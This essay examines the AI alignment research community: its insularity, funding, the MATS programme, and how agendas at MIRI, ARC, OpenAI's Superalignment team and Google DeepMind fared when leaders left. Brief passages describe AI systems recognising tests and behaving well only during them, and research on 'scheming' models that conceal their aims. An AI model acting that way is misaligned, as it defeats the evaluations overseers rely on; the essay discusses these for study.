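Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum where anybody can post. Its more selective sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members. According to the publication Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote about why alignment researchers outside universities said they did not publish in academic venues. They said they did not know how to write academic papers or were too busy, and some also said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. This last reason would explain why their work seldom reached anyone who might have disagreed.

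They have a good reason to avoid journals, though. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

Alignment research has fewer funding sources than most sciences. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent more than 205 million dollars on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving also funds MATS and is Transformer's main funder. Grantmakers' staff were among those who rated MATS's mentors, so a funder's opinion could affect newcomers both when they look for a training place and when they apply for a grant.

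Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, gave a similar explanation in a 2024 paper, writing that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Hendrycks's account does not fit well with MATS's record, since its advisers included grantmakers and still accepted relatively few interpretability mentors. It would fit better if funding had drawn people into the subject before they applied.

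AI companies attract newcomers with money and access to the strongest models. A typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Companies also decide what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Projects never started for this reason would leave no rejections to count, just as when Alzheimer's researchers avoided unfundable ideas.

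### Studies of the field

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied the field from outside and argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its forums, career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. This path is plausible, but they described one community in depth without comparing it with others, so they cannot say whether it is more closed than, say, computational linguistics.

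Roytburg and Miller compared researchers in AI safety with those in AI ethics, which studies harms AI already causes, such as bias. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, sorted the papers and their authors by the vocabulary of the titles and abstracts, and mapped who had written with whom. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1 per cent joined two people from the same field. The share was 73.5 per cent among links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent among links involving an ethics researcher.

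These three figures are consistent if, for every link between the camps, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. If co-authors had paired up without regard to camp, about 51 per cent of links would have stayed inside one, so the separation is real. But the calculation assumes two camps. About half of the authors in the network had used both vocabularies, so it must have left them out or assigned them to a side.

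When Roytburg and Miller deleted the 100 best-connected authors from the map, the same-camp share rose to 85.8 per cent, and deleting 400 raised it to 90.7. Eminent people were connecting the two camps, whereas in the life sciences outsiders moved in after a star died. But deleting authors from a map cannot show how people would respond to a real departure, after which others might build new links. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears, and does not examine the divisions between agendas within safety.

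*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is based on 17 interviews with AI safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight interviewees thought the field was too insular, and four thought that people deferred too much to a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

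Nine thought that the field relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments, chiefly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Alex Turner objected to Bostrom's warning that training a system with rewards makes it want to maximise reward, saying that this might prove true of some systems but was not a basic property of the method. Two criticised MIRI for relying on idealised agents such as AIXI. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, replied that theory had been the best anyone could do before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on, although he thought the best work was now empirical.

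Nobody from MIRI took part because the staff the interviewer approached were unavailable, so MIRI had little chance to answer the criticism, much of which was about it. The counts are also minimums, since the interviewer did not ask everyone about every topic. Four people raised deference, and the other thirteen may have agreed, disagreed or never thought about it.

### Reasons to doubt the founders' hold

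Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack". He wrote that whenever a skilled newcomer has their own vision, they pursue a new direction and do not speed up anyone else's work. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's programme and Christiano's had no synergy. Soares saw this as bad news because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would not halve the time needed. But if he is right, the founders have not drawn their most able successors into their own agendas. The claim is partly true by definition, since Soares would be unlikely to say that someone who extended another researcher's agenda had their own vision, and it mostly leaves out the many newcomers who do follow an existing agenda.

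Rapid growth should weaken the founders' influence too, though it may not if established people approve the teachers. About one in ten MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation, including Apollo Research and Timaeus, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* says the programme looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook". But suppose ten founders approve 50 mentors, and each mentor trains four newcomers. The founders are then only 4 per cent of a field of 260, but everyone else was either approved by them or trained by a mentor they approved.

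The best evidence that newcomers do not simply follow their elders is open disagreement within the field. Of the FAR.AI interviewees, seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Interviewees criticised the founders by name while still working in the field, whereas Rachael Neve's complaints about amyloid research reached the public after she had left. However, the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the disagreement. Everyone interviewed also at least partly accepted that AI might threaten humanity's existence, so the interviews could not reveal disagreement about the field's basic premise.

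### Influence from good work and influence from position

Christiano's preference method spread well beyond the people who knew him because engineers with no interest in alignment could see that it made chatbots people preferred, and their companies had a financial stake in building such chatbots. His proposals for supervising systems that people cannot judge have had no comparable test, but the success of the preference method presumably won them more attention. Merton described the same process in the older sciences.

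Yudkowsky had no university post or seat on a grant panel when he began, so his early readers had no career reason to agree with him. He persuaded them by argument, though persuasive writing is weaker evidence than a working method. The people he convinced went on to run some of the organisations that now hire and fund others, so a newcomer today may accept his arguments because they find them convincing or because their colleagues accept them.

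MATS alumni describe both kinds of benefit. In an opt-in survey by MATS, 32 credited the programme with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Respondents could presumably choose more than one. Someone who gained all four cannot reliably tell which led to their next job.

MATS has the data for a better test. Its *Stream–applicant matching* covers 108 people who accepted places for summer 2026. Of these, 40 joined the stream they had ranked first, 24 joined one they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list. If the 24 are as likely as the 40 to be working on their mentor's agenda in five years, that would suggest that early placement has a lasting effect whatever people originally wanted. If most of the 24 have gone back to their first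 choice, that would suggest that newcomers are less pliable than critics fear. MATS would need to allow for any difference in ability between the two groups, and with only 24 people in one of them, chance could greatly affect the result.

### Barriers in alignment and in older sciences

Journals are a much weaker barrier in alignment than in economics, where an editor's colleagues roughly doubled their output in the editor's journal. An unknown alignment researcher can post a result online the day it is finished, but getting anyone to read it is harder. A well-known name or Alignment Forum membership probably helps with that as much as status does in other fields.

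Funding is probably a stronger barrier. An American biologist rejected by one NIH panel can often apply to another panel or institute. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so non-profits depend heavily on a few donors who know one another. Companies also fund the work, but on their own terms.

Akerlof and Michaillat's tenure model assumes lifelong appointments and students who never change their minds. Neither assumption suits AI alignment, where jobs turn over faster and a first commitment lasts about three months. A fellow who dislikes an agenda loses a summer, while a doctoral student might lose years. But most fellows stay in the field. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Fellows may change agendas and still belong to the same group of people who rate one another.

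Outsiders in the life sciences seem to have avoided subjects that a star dominated, whereas academics at first stayed out of alignment largely because they looked down on it. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most considered it "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". So the early community was insular partly because few others wanted to join. That explanation is weaker now that MATS has about 18 applicants for every place.

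Outsiders also have limited access to leading models, a barrier more like those in particle physics than in biology. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only its developer can examine it fully. Krueger said many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report little more access than academics have.

### Telling a failed agenda from a working one

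An entrenched agenda does the most harm when nobody can tell it has failed. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research is harder to assess than ordinary AI research because researchers must show that something will not happen. They can test an image classifier by checking whether it labels pictures correctly, but a safety method has to prevent rare disasters, including in situations nobody thought to test.

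Suppose one agenda produces systems that fail dangerously once in 1,000 uses, and another produces systems that fail once in 10,000. An evaluator tests a system from each agenda 500 times and rejects it if it fails at all. The chance of no failures is

0.999^500 = 61 per cent for the worse system and 0.9999^500 = 95 per cent for the better one.

So the evaluator catches the worse system only 39 per cent of the time. More tests would help as long as systems behave the same way in tests as they do in use. If the systems can recognise a test and behave well during it, both will pass however long the testing lasts. In that case, as in the tenure model, even a slight bias among the people choosing could decide which agenda survives.

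Navaie also tried to measure how the field checks its claims. He read ten alignment papers and recorded whether each met five standards.

| Standard | Papers that met it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0% | 0–28% |
| States remaining risk or uncertainty | 90% | 60–98% |
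| Complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |

The range for independent verification is wide because the sample is so small. When none of n papers passes, the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 28 per cent for ten papers and would be 11 per cent for thirty. Navaie coded all ten papers himself and calls the exercise a pilot for a larger study with a second coder. He treats the missing verification as his strongest result, but the test is harsh. A paper announcing a new finding can rarely cite a replication of it, in any field, because nobody has had time to do one. A fairer test would take papers a few years old and check whether another group had since repeated the main experiment.

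Some agendas are much easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a model can try to break its safeguards and find out within days whether they hold. Interpretability is harder to judge. Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, told FAR.AI's interviewer that researchers had plenty of traction on testing models from the outside, but none on interpretability and "no good definition for it". In agent foundations, a mathematician can check a proof, but deciding whether its assumptions describe any real machine takes philosophical judgement. A mistaken approach could therefore last longest where the field relies most on the judgement of senior people.

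Even experiments can mislead when the same people design and interpret them. Transformer quotes a team that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system conceals its aims, with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists credited chimpanzees with more grammar than the evidence supported. The team took the risk of scheming seriously but noted that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers and already expected powerful AI soon. Ape researchers could seldom check one another's findings, since few laboratories could raise a chimpanzee. A sceptic can repeat an experiment on a publicly available AI model within weeks, so the field could find out fairly easily whether its critics are right on this question.

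## What happened to alignment agendas when their leaders left or changed their minds

Alignment research has lost several leaders since 2021. Some moved to another organisation, and others kept their posts but gave up the work they were known for. Unlike the 452 life scientists studied by Azoulay and colleagues, who had died, these researchers could still recruit students and answer critics, and some took their staff with them.

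### MIRI turns from research to policy

MIRI made the most drastic change. Its theorists had spent years on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents. In January 2024, MIRI published a strategy update saying it had put policy and communication above research since 2023. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

MIRI's leaders said they turned to persuading governments because they thought the field very unlikely to solve alignment in time. They thought persuasion slightly more likely to succeed, because ChatGPT had started a public discussion of extinction. *May 2024 Newsletter* (MIRI, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, which made them more pessimistic. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reports that Malo Bourgon had replaced Nate Soares as chief executive,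 and that MIRI was hiring for a new team on the technical side of AI regulation. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

MIRI's Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI described this as parting ways and said Scott Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it. In August he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding, but he was going back to the research anyway. Another mathematical programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, continued outside MIRI. ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel and a second researcher to work on it while MIRI was turning away from mathematics. Agent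 foundations also had its own stream at MATS in summer 2026, so followers kept the agenda going after MIRI had dropped it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares do not fit Planck's principle neatly, since they gave up a programme they had spent much of their careers on, though they did not adopt a rival's view. The strategy update records their belief that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by copying minds into computers. They still thought the problem was as hard as they had always claimed, but they had changed their minds about whether anyone could solve it in time.

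Nobody has counted how many outsiders took up agent foundations after the team lost its institutional home. The biomedical subfields are a poor guide, because grants to non-collaborators rose after a star scientist's death, while Demski and his colleagues had to look for money. One reader of the update worried that MIRI would win little political influence but succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". A founder who declares a problem hopeless might well deter newcomers more than one who dominates it. The field as a whole kept growing, but it might have grown faster without that discouragement.

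### Christiano leaves, and comes back

Paul Christiano has left two agendas that he led, and returned to one of them. He led alignment research at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He left to do more theoretical work, and has said that he would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's departure had not left him managing the team. Jan Leike took over, and OpenAI kept using Christiano's preference method. The method became part of ChatGPT in 2022, so it did not need a senior researcher to defend it.

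In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its early work sought a way to find out what an AI system knows but does not report. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visiting physicist, gives the example of a system that predicts what a bank's security cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the system may correctly predict a normal picture while its internal model of the world includes the burglary. ARC also started a project to test what AI models can do, which became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board, but METR's page *Paul Christiano* lists him as no longer affiliated.

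In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, where he was to test frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. ARC carried on under Jacob Hilton, who had worked on preference training at OpenAI and, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, has a doctorate in set theory.

In 2025, with its founder in government, ARC reorganised its work around a narrower goal, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out. Suppose a model will do something catastrophic on one input in 10¹⁸. Testing it on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ tries to find one failure. But suppose somebody who understood the model's workings could show that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. About three million tests would be enough to estimate the three chances, and multiplying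 them gives

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Real networks will not break down so neatly, and ARC's researchers expect the explanations to be as large as the networks themselves and perhaps as hard for a person to read. Their aim is an algorithm that can use such an explanation. They call their guiding conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network there is an estimator which, given a good enough explanation, does at least as well as random testing for the same amount of computing. In its simple form the condition is

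(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the outputs.

The estimator's expected squared error must match that of random testing with 1/ε² samples, so for ε = 0.1 it must do as well as 100 random tests. This version has a loophole, because the "explanation" could contain the answer. ARC closed it by adding a second input, chosen at random, and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over the choices of that input.

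The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC's researchers admit they cannot define. Roughly, it must never assume that a network treats unseen inputs like the ones already seen. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs and nobody can explain why, a sampling method would guess that the average output is 1. A mechanistic estimator whose analysis suggests an average of 0 would correct its estimate for only those hundred inputs, out of all the possible ones. The rule is meant to handle a model that behaves well whenever an input looks like a test.

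The researcher who described the new goal thought ARC was making its fastest progress since at least 2022, and credited the goal. This is weak evidence that Christiano's absence freed ARC to move on, as Azoulay and colleagues found that subfields did, because the researcher was judging his own organisation's work in a post that also advertised jobs there. Christiano was also not really absent, since ARC later named him among the people behind one of its results.

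Outsiders did come in, mostly by invitation. ARC recruits from computer science, mathematics and theoretical physics, usually through a ten-week visit. The physicist's host, Mike Winer, had a post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and is now one of ARC's five full-time researchers. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) recommends giving separate pieces of the problem to academics who each specialize in one kind of mathematical function, and ARC has opened part of the work to anyone through a public contest. These newcomers bring methods from elsewhere, like the ones who entered the biomedical subfields, but ARC chooses the questions they work on.

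The 2026 account acknowledges that the new goal has displaced other work. ARC had hoped to detect when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, but it has postponed that work because the writer "can't even begin to articulate" how it would be done. He says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a system to. He also writes that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to solve even simple examples of finding and describing the structure inside a trained network. ARC had also pointed its readers to a series of posts from spring 2025 in which David Matolcsi, who had left its staff, set out the obstacles he saw. The leading amyloid researchers did not help Ruth Itzhaki reach readers in this way.

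In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director to lead an agenda that had been rebuilt while he was away. He gives it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks a failure might become clear within 6 to 12 months. He also now thinks an essay he wrote in 2016 gave too much weight to inventing new methods and too little to scientific understanding, which he now believes should be most of the field's work.

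In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed the company's former head of alignment research to the foundation's board and safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board, although Axios reported that he had joined both boards. As a government adviser, he must now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. More than five years after leaving OpenAI, he again has some authority over its safety practices. Unlike a death, a departure can be followed by a return, so a study that treated his 2021 departure as permanent would misclassify it.

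### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. This plan took up Christiano's question of how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems.

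The team's main published experiment, in December 2023, used a small model as the teacher of a large one, in place of a human teaching a superhuman system. The small model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. They measured how much of the large model's ability survived:

recovered share = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is what the large model scores after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks the large model usually outperformed its teacher, though it remained below its ceiling. On predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, it recovered much less.

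In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving OpenAI. Sutskever expressed confidence in the company and mentioned a new project. But Leike wrote in posts on 17 May that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, with John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment work.

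Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. He announced that his new team would work on supervising systems that people cannot easily judge, training strong models with weak teachers, and automating alignment research, which was essentially the old programme. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence, in June, and Schulman followed Leike to Anthropic in August.

The agenda lost its place at OpenAI because, on Leike's account, the company wanted the computing power for other things. No experiment had refuted the agenda, and no rival had displaced it. Leike was one party to the dispute, and OpenAI's leaders maintained that they took safety seriously, but the company ended the team less than a year into a four-year plan. A laboratory head with an NIH grant usually has several years of funding that nobody can divert to a product. An alignment leader employed by a company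 may be famous and run a large team but still depend on how the company next decides to allocate its computing power.

*Superstar Extinction* found that co-authors' output fell for years after a star scientist died. Leike's collaborators, however, could apply to work for him again after he left OpenAI, and some did. An agenda can therefore continue almost unchanged at another organization after its leader leaves, though a count of OpenAI's papers alone would make it look as if the agenda had collapsed.

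### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

At Google DeepMind the leader stayed and the agenda changed. Neel Nanda's team worked on mechanistic interpretability, the agenda that Chris Olah began. Much of the field had put its hopes in sparse autoencoders. When a language model reads a word, its internal state is a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₙ, and rewrites the state as

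x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one word. In the simplest version, training keeps the rewritten state close to the original while penalising the total of the strengths. Researchers hoped that each direction would stand for one idea a person could recognise, such as a place name or a request for something dangerous. In 2024 Nanda's team had published hundreds of sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use, so it had a good deal invested in the method.

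In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the same team, tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. They used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples, and compared them with a linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each number in x by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high. The probe did better, though it is among the tools in the field that need the least compute. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for the time being.

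*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders on several tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, though it did not rule out that sparse autoencoders might help elsewhere. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers on the project recalled that promising results kept disappearing once they looked for a stronger method to compare against, which was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". Nanda was a co-author, so people who had promoted the method were also producing evidence against it.

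In December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up its wider aim of reverse-engineering whole networks and turned to problems closer to the safety of real systems, measuring progress on test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on work at Anthropic on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, where the simple method of adding a chosen direction to the model's internal state had worked better than more complicated ones. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

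Several people disagreed. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody, not even Newton or Darwin, could say in advance how the most important discoveries would prove useful. The point is fair about Newton, but the same argument would justify any research programme, including one that never discovers anything. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability takes more resources than competing methods, which treat the network as a closed box. If a test task alone decides which work continues, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. Someone who shares this worry could accept every result about linear probes and still want to understand the network, because a probe shows that a request is probably harmful but not how the model will use that information.

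ARC's researchers still hold the ambitious goal, but in a form that no longer involves human readers. Work on sparse autoencoders has also continued elsewhere, with discouraging results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an artificial test in which the true features were known. Three of the four designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data well without having learned the right features.

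Of these cases, this one counts most clearly against Planck's principle. Nanda, a leading figure, abandoned a method within about a year of his own group promoting it, and he gave a reason that others could check. Testing the method took little time and few resources, as it had for the vision researchers who took up neural networks after 2012. He was also young and had a secure position in the field, so he risked less than most people who admit such a mistake.

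Newcomers may have followed him for other reasons, though. A MATS scholar who joined him in 2023 to study sparse autoencoders and one who joined in 2026 to avoid them may both have been trusting his judgement. The independent results suggest that he was right about the tools, but they provide much less evidence about the larger goal. A field that deferred to its leading figures would give up that goal as readily as the tools.

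### Departures compared with deaths

Leaders left or changed their minds for different reasons, and those reasons affect what one can infer from what happened next. MIRI's founders gave up because they thought their work would come too late. Leike resigned over resources, Christiano left ARC for government, and Nanda's team changed course after its approach did poorly in a test the team ran. A fall in activity after MIRI's decision could come from the decision itself or from whatever had discouraged its leaders. The same difficulty applies to most voluntary departures, including retirement.

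Research agendas can also change in smaller ways, without anyone disowning earlier work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, changed executive directors in January 2025, when Jesse Clifton stepped down. That year it refocused its research, partly on the personas that AI models adopt. The new work differed from much of the old, but the experimental researcher hired to do it came from the organisation's own summer fellowship.

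In several of these cases, people who had worked with the leader took over. Leike succeeded Christiano at OpenAI, Hilton ran ARC in Christiano's absence, and the agent foundations researchers carried on by themselves. In the life sciences, by contrast, collaborators withdrew from a star scientist's subject after the star died, and outsiders moved in. Perhaps collaborators stay when the leader can still advise them, or perhaps alignment agendas are so young that few outsiders could take them over.

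### What it would take to measure an effect

A handful of cases without controls cannot measure the effect of a leader's departure. Counting generously, there are six here: the changes at MIRI, OpenAI's Superalignment team, Google DeepMind and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Christiano's two departures. The study of 452 deaths estimated the rise in non-collaborators' papers with a standard error of 0.029. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of leaders, then even a perfectly matched study of six would have a standard error of

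0.029 × √(452/6) ≈ 0.25.

Newcomers' output would have to rise by about 65 per cent before anyone could distinguish the change from chance, far more than the 8.6 per cent rise in the life sciences.

A useful study would list every alignment agenda that had a recognisable leader in some past year, say 2020, and follow all of them, because a sample drawn from remembered departures would favour the dramatic ones. It would then use difference-in-differences to compare agendas whose leader left with similar ones whose leader stayed. It would have to count preprints and forum posts as well as conference papers, and could group them with software like PubMed's.

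The study would also have to follow people between employers. Suppose a company produces 20 papers a year on an agenda and a rival produces 5. The leader moves to the rival with half the team, and the next year the company produces 9 papers and the rival 16. Counting only the company's papers would show a fall of 55 per cent, and using the rival as the comparison would show a larger one, even though total output on the agenda stayed at 25 papers.

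MATS could provide the quickest evidence, because its applicants rank the streams they want to join. If a mentor leaves one stream and a similar stream keeps its mentor, comparing the change in first choices for each would show, within a single admissions round, how much newcomers had been choosing streams for the mentor and how much for the problem. MATS would need to record why each mentor left, because a move to a government job is little evidence of an agenda's prospects, while a departure because the agenda has failed gives applicants a good reason to look elsewhere.
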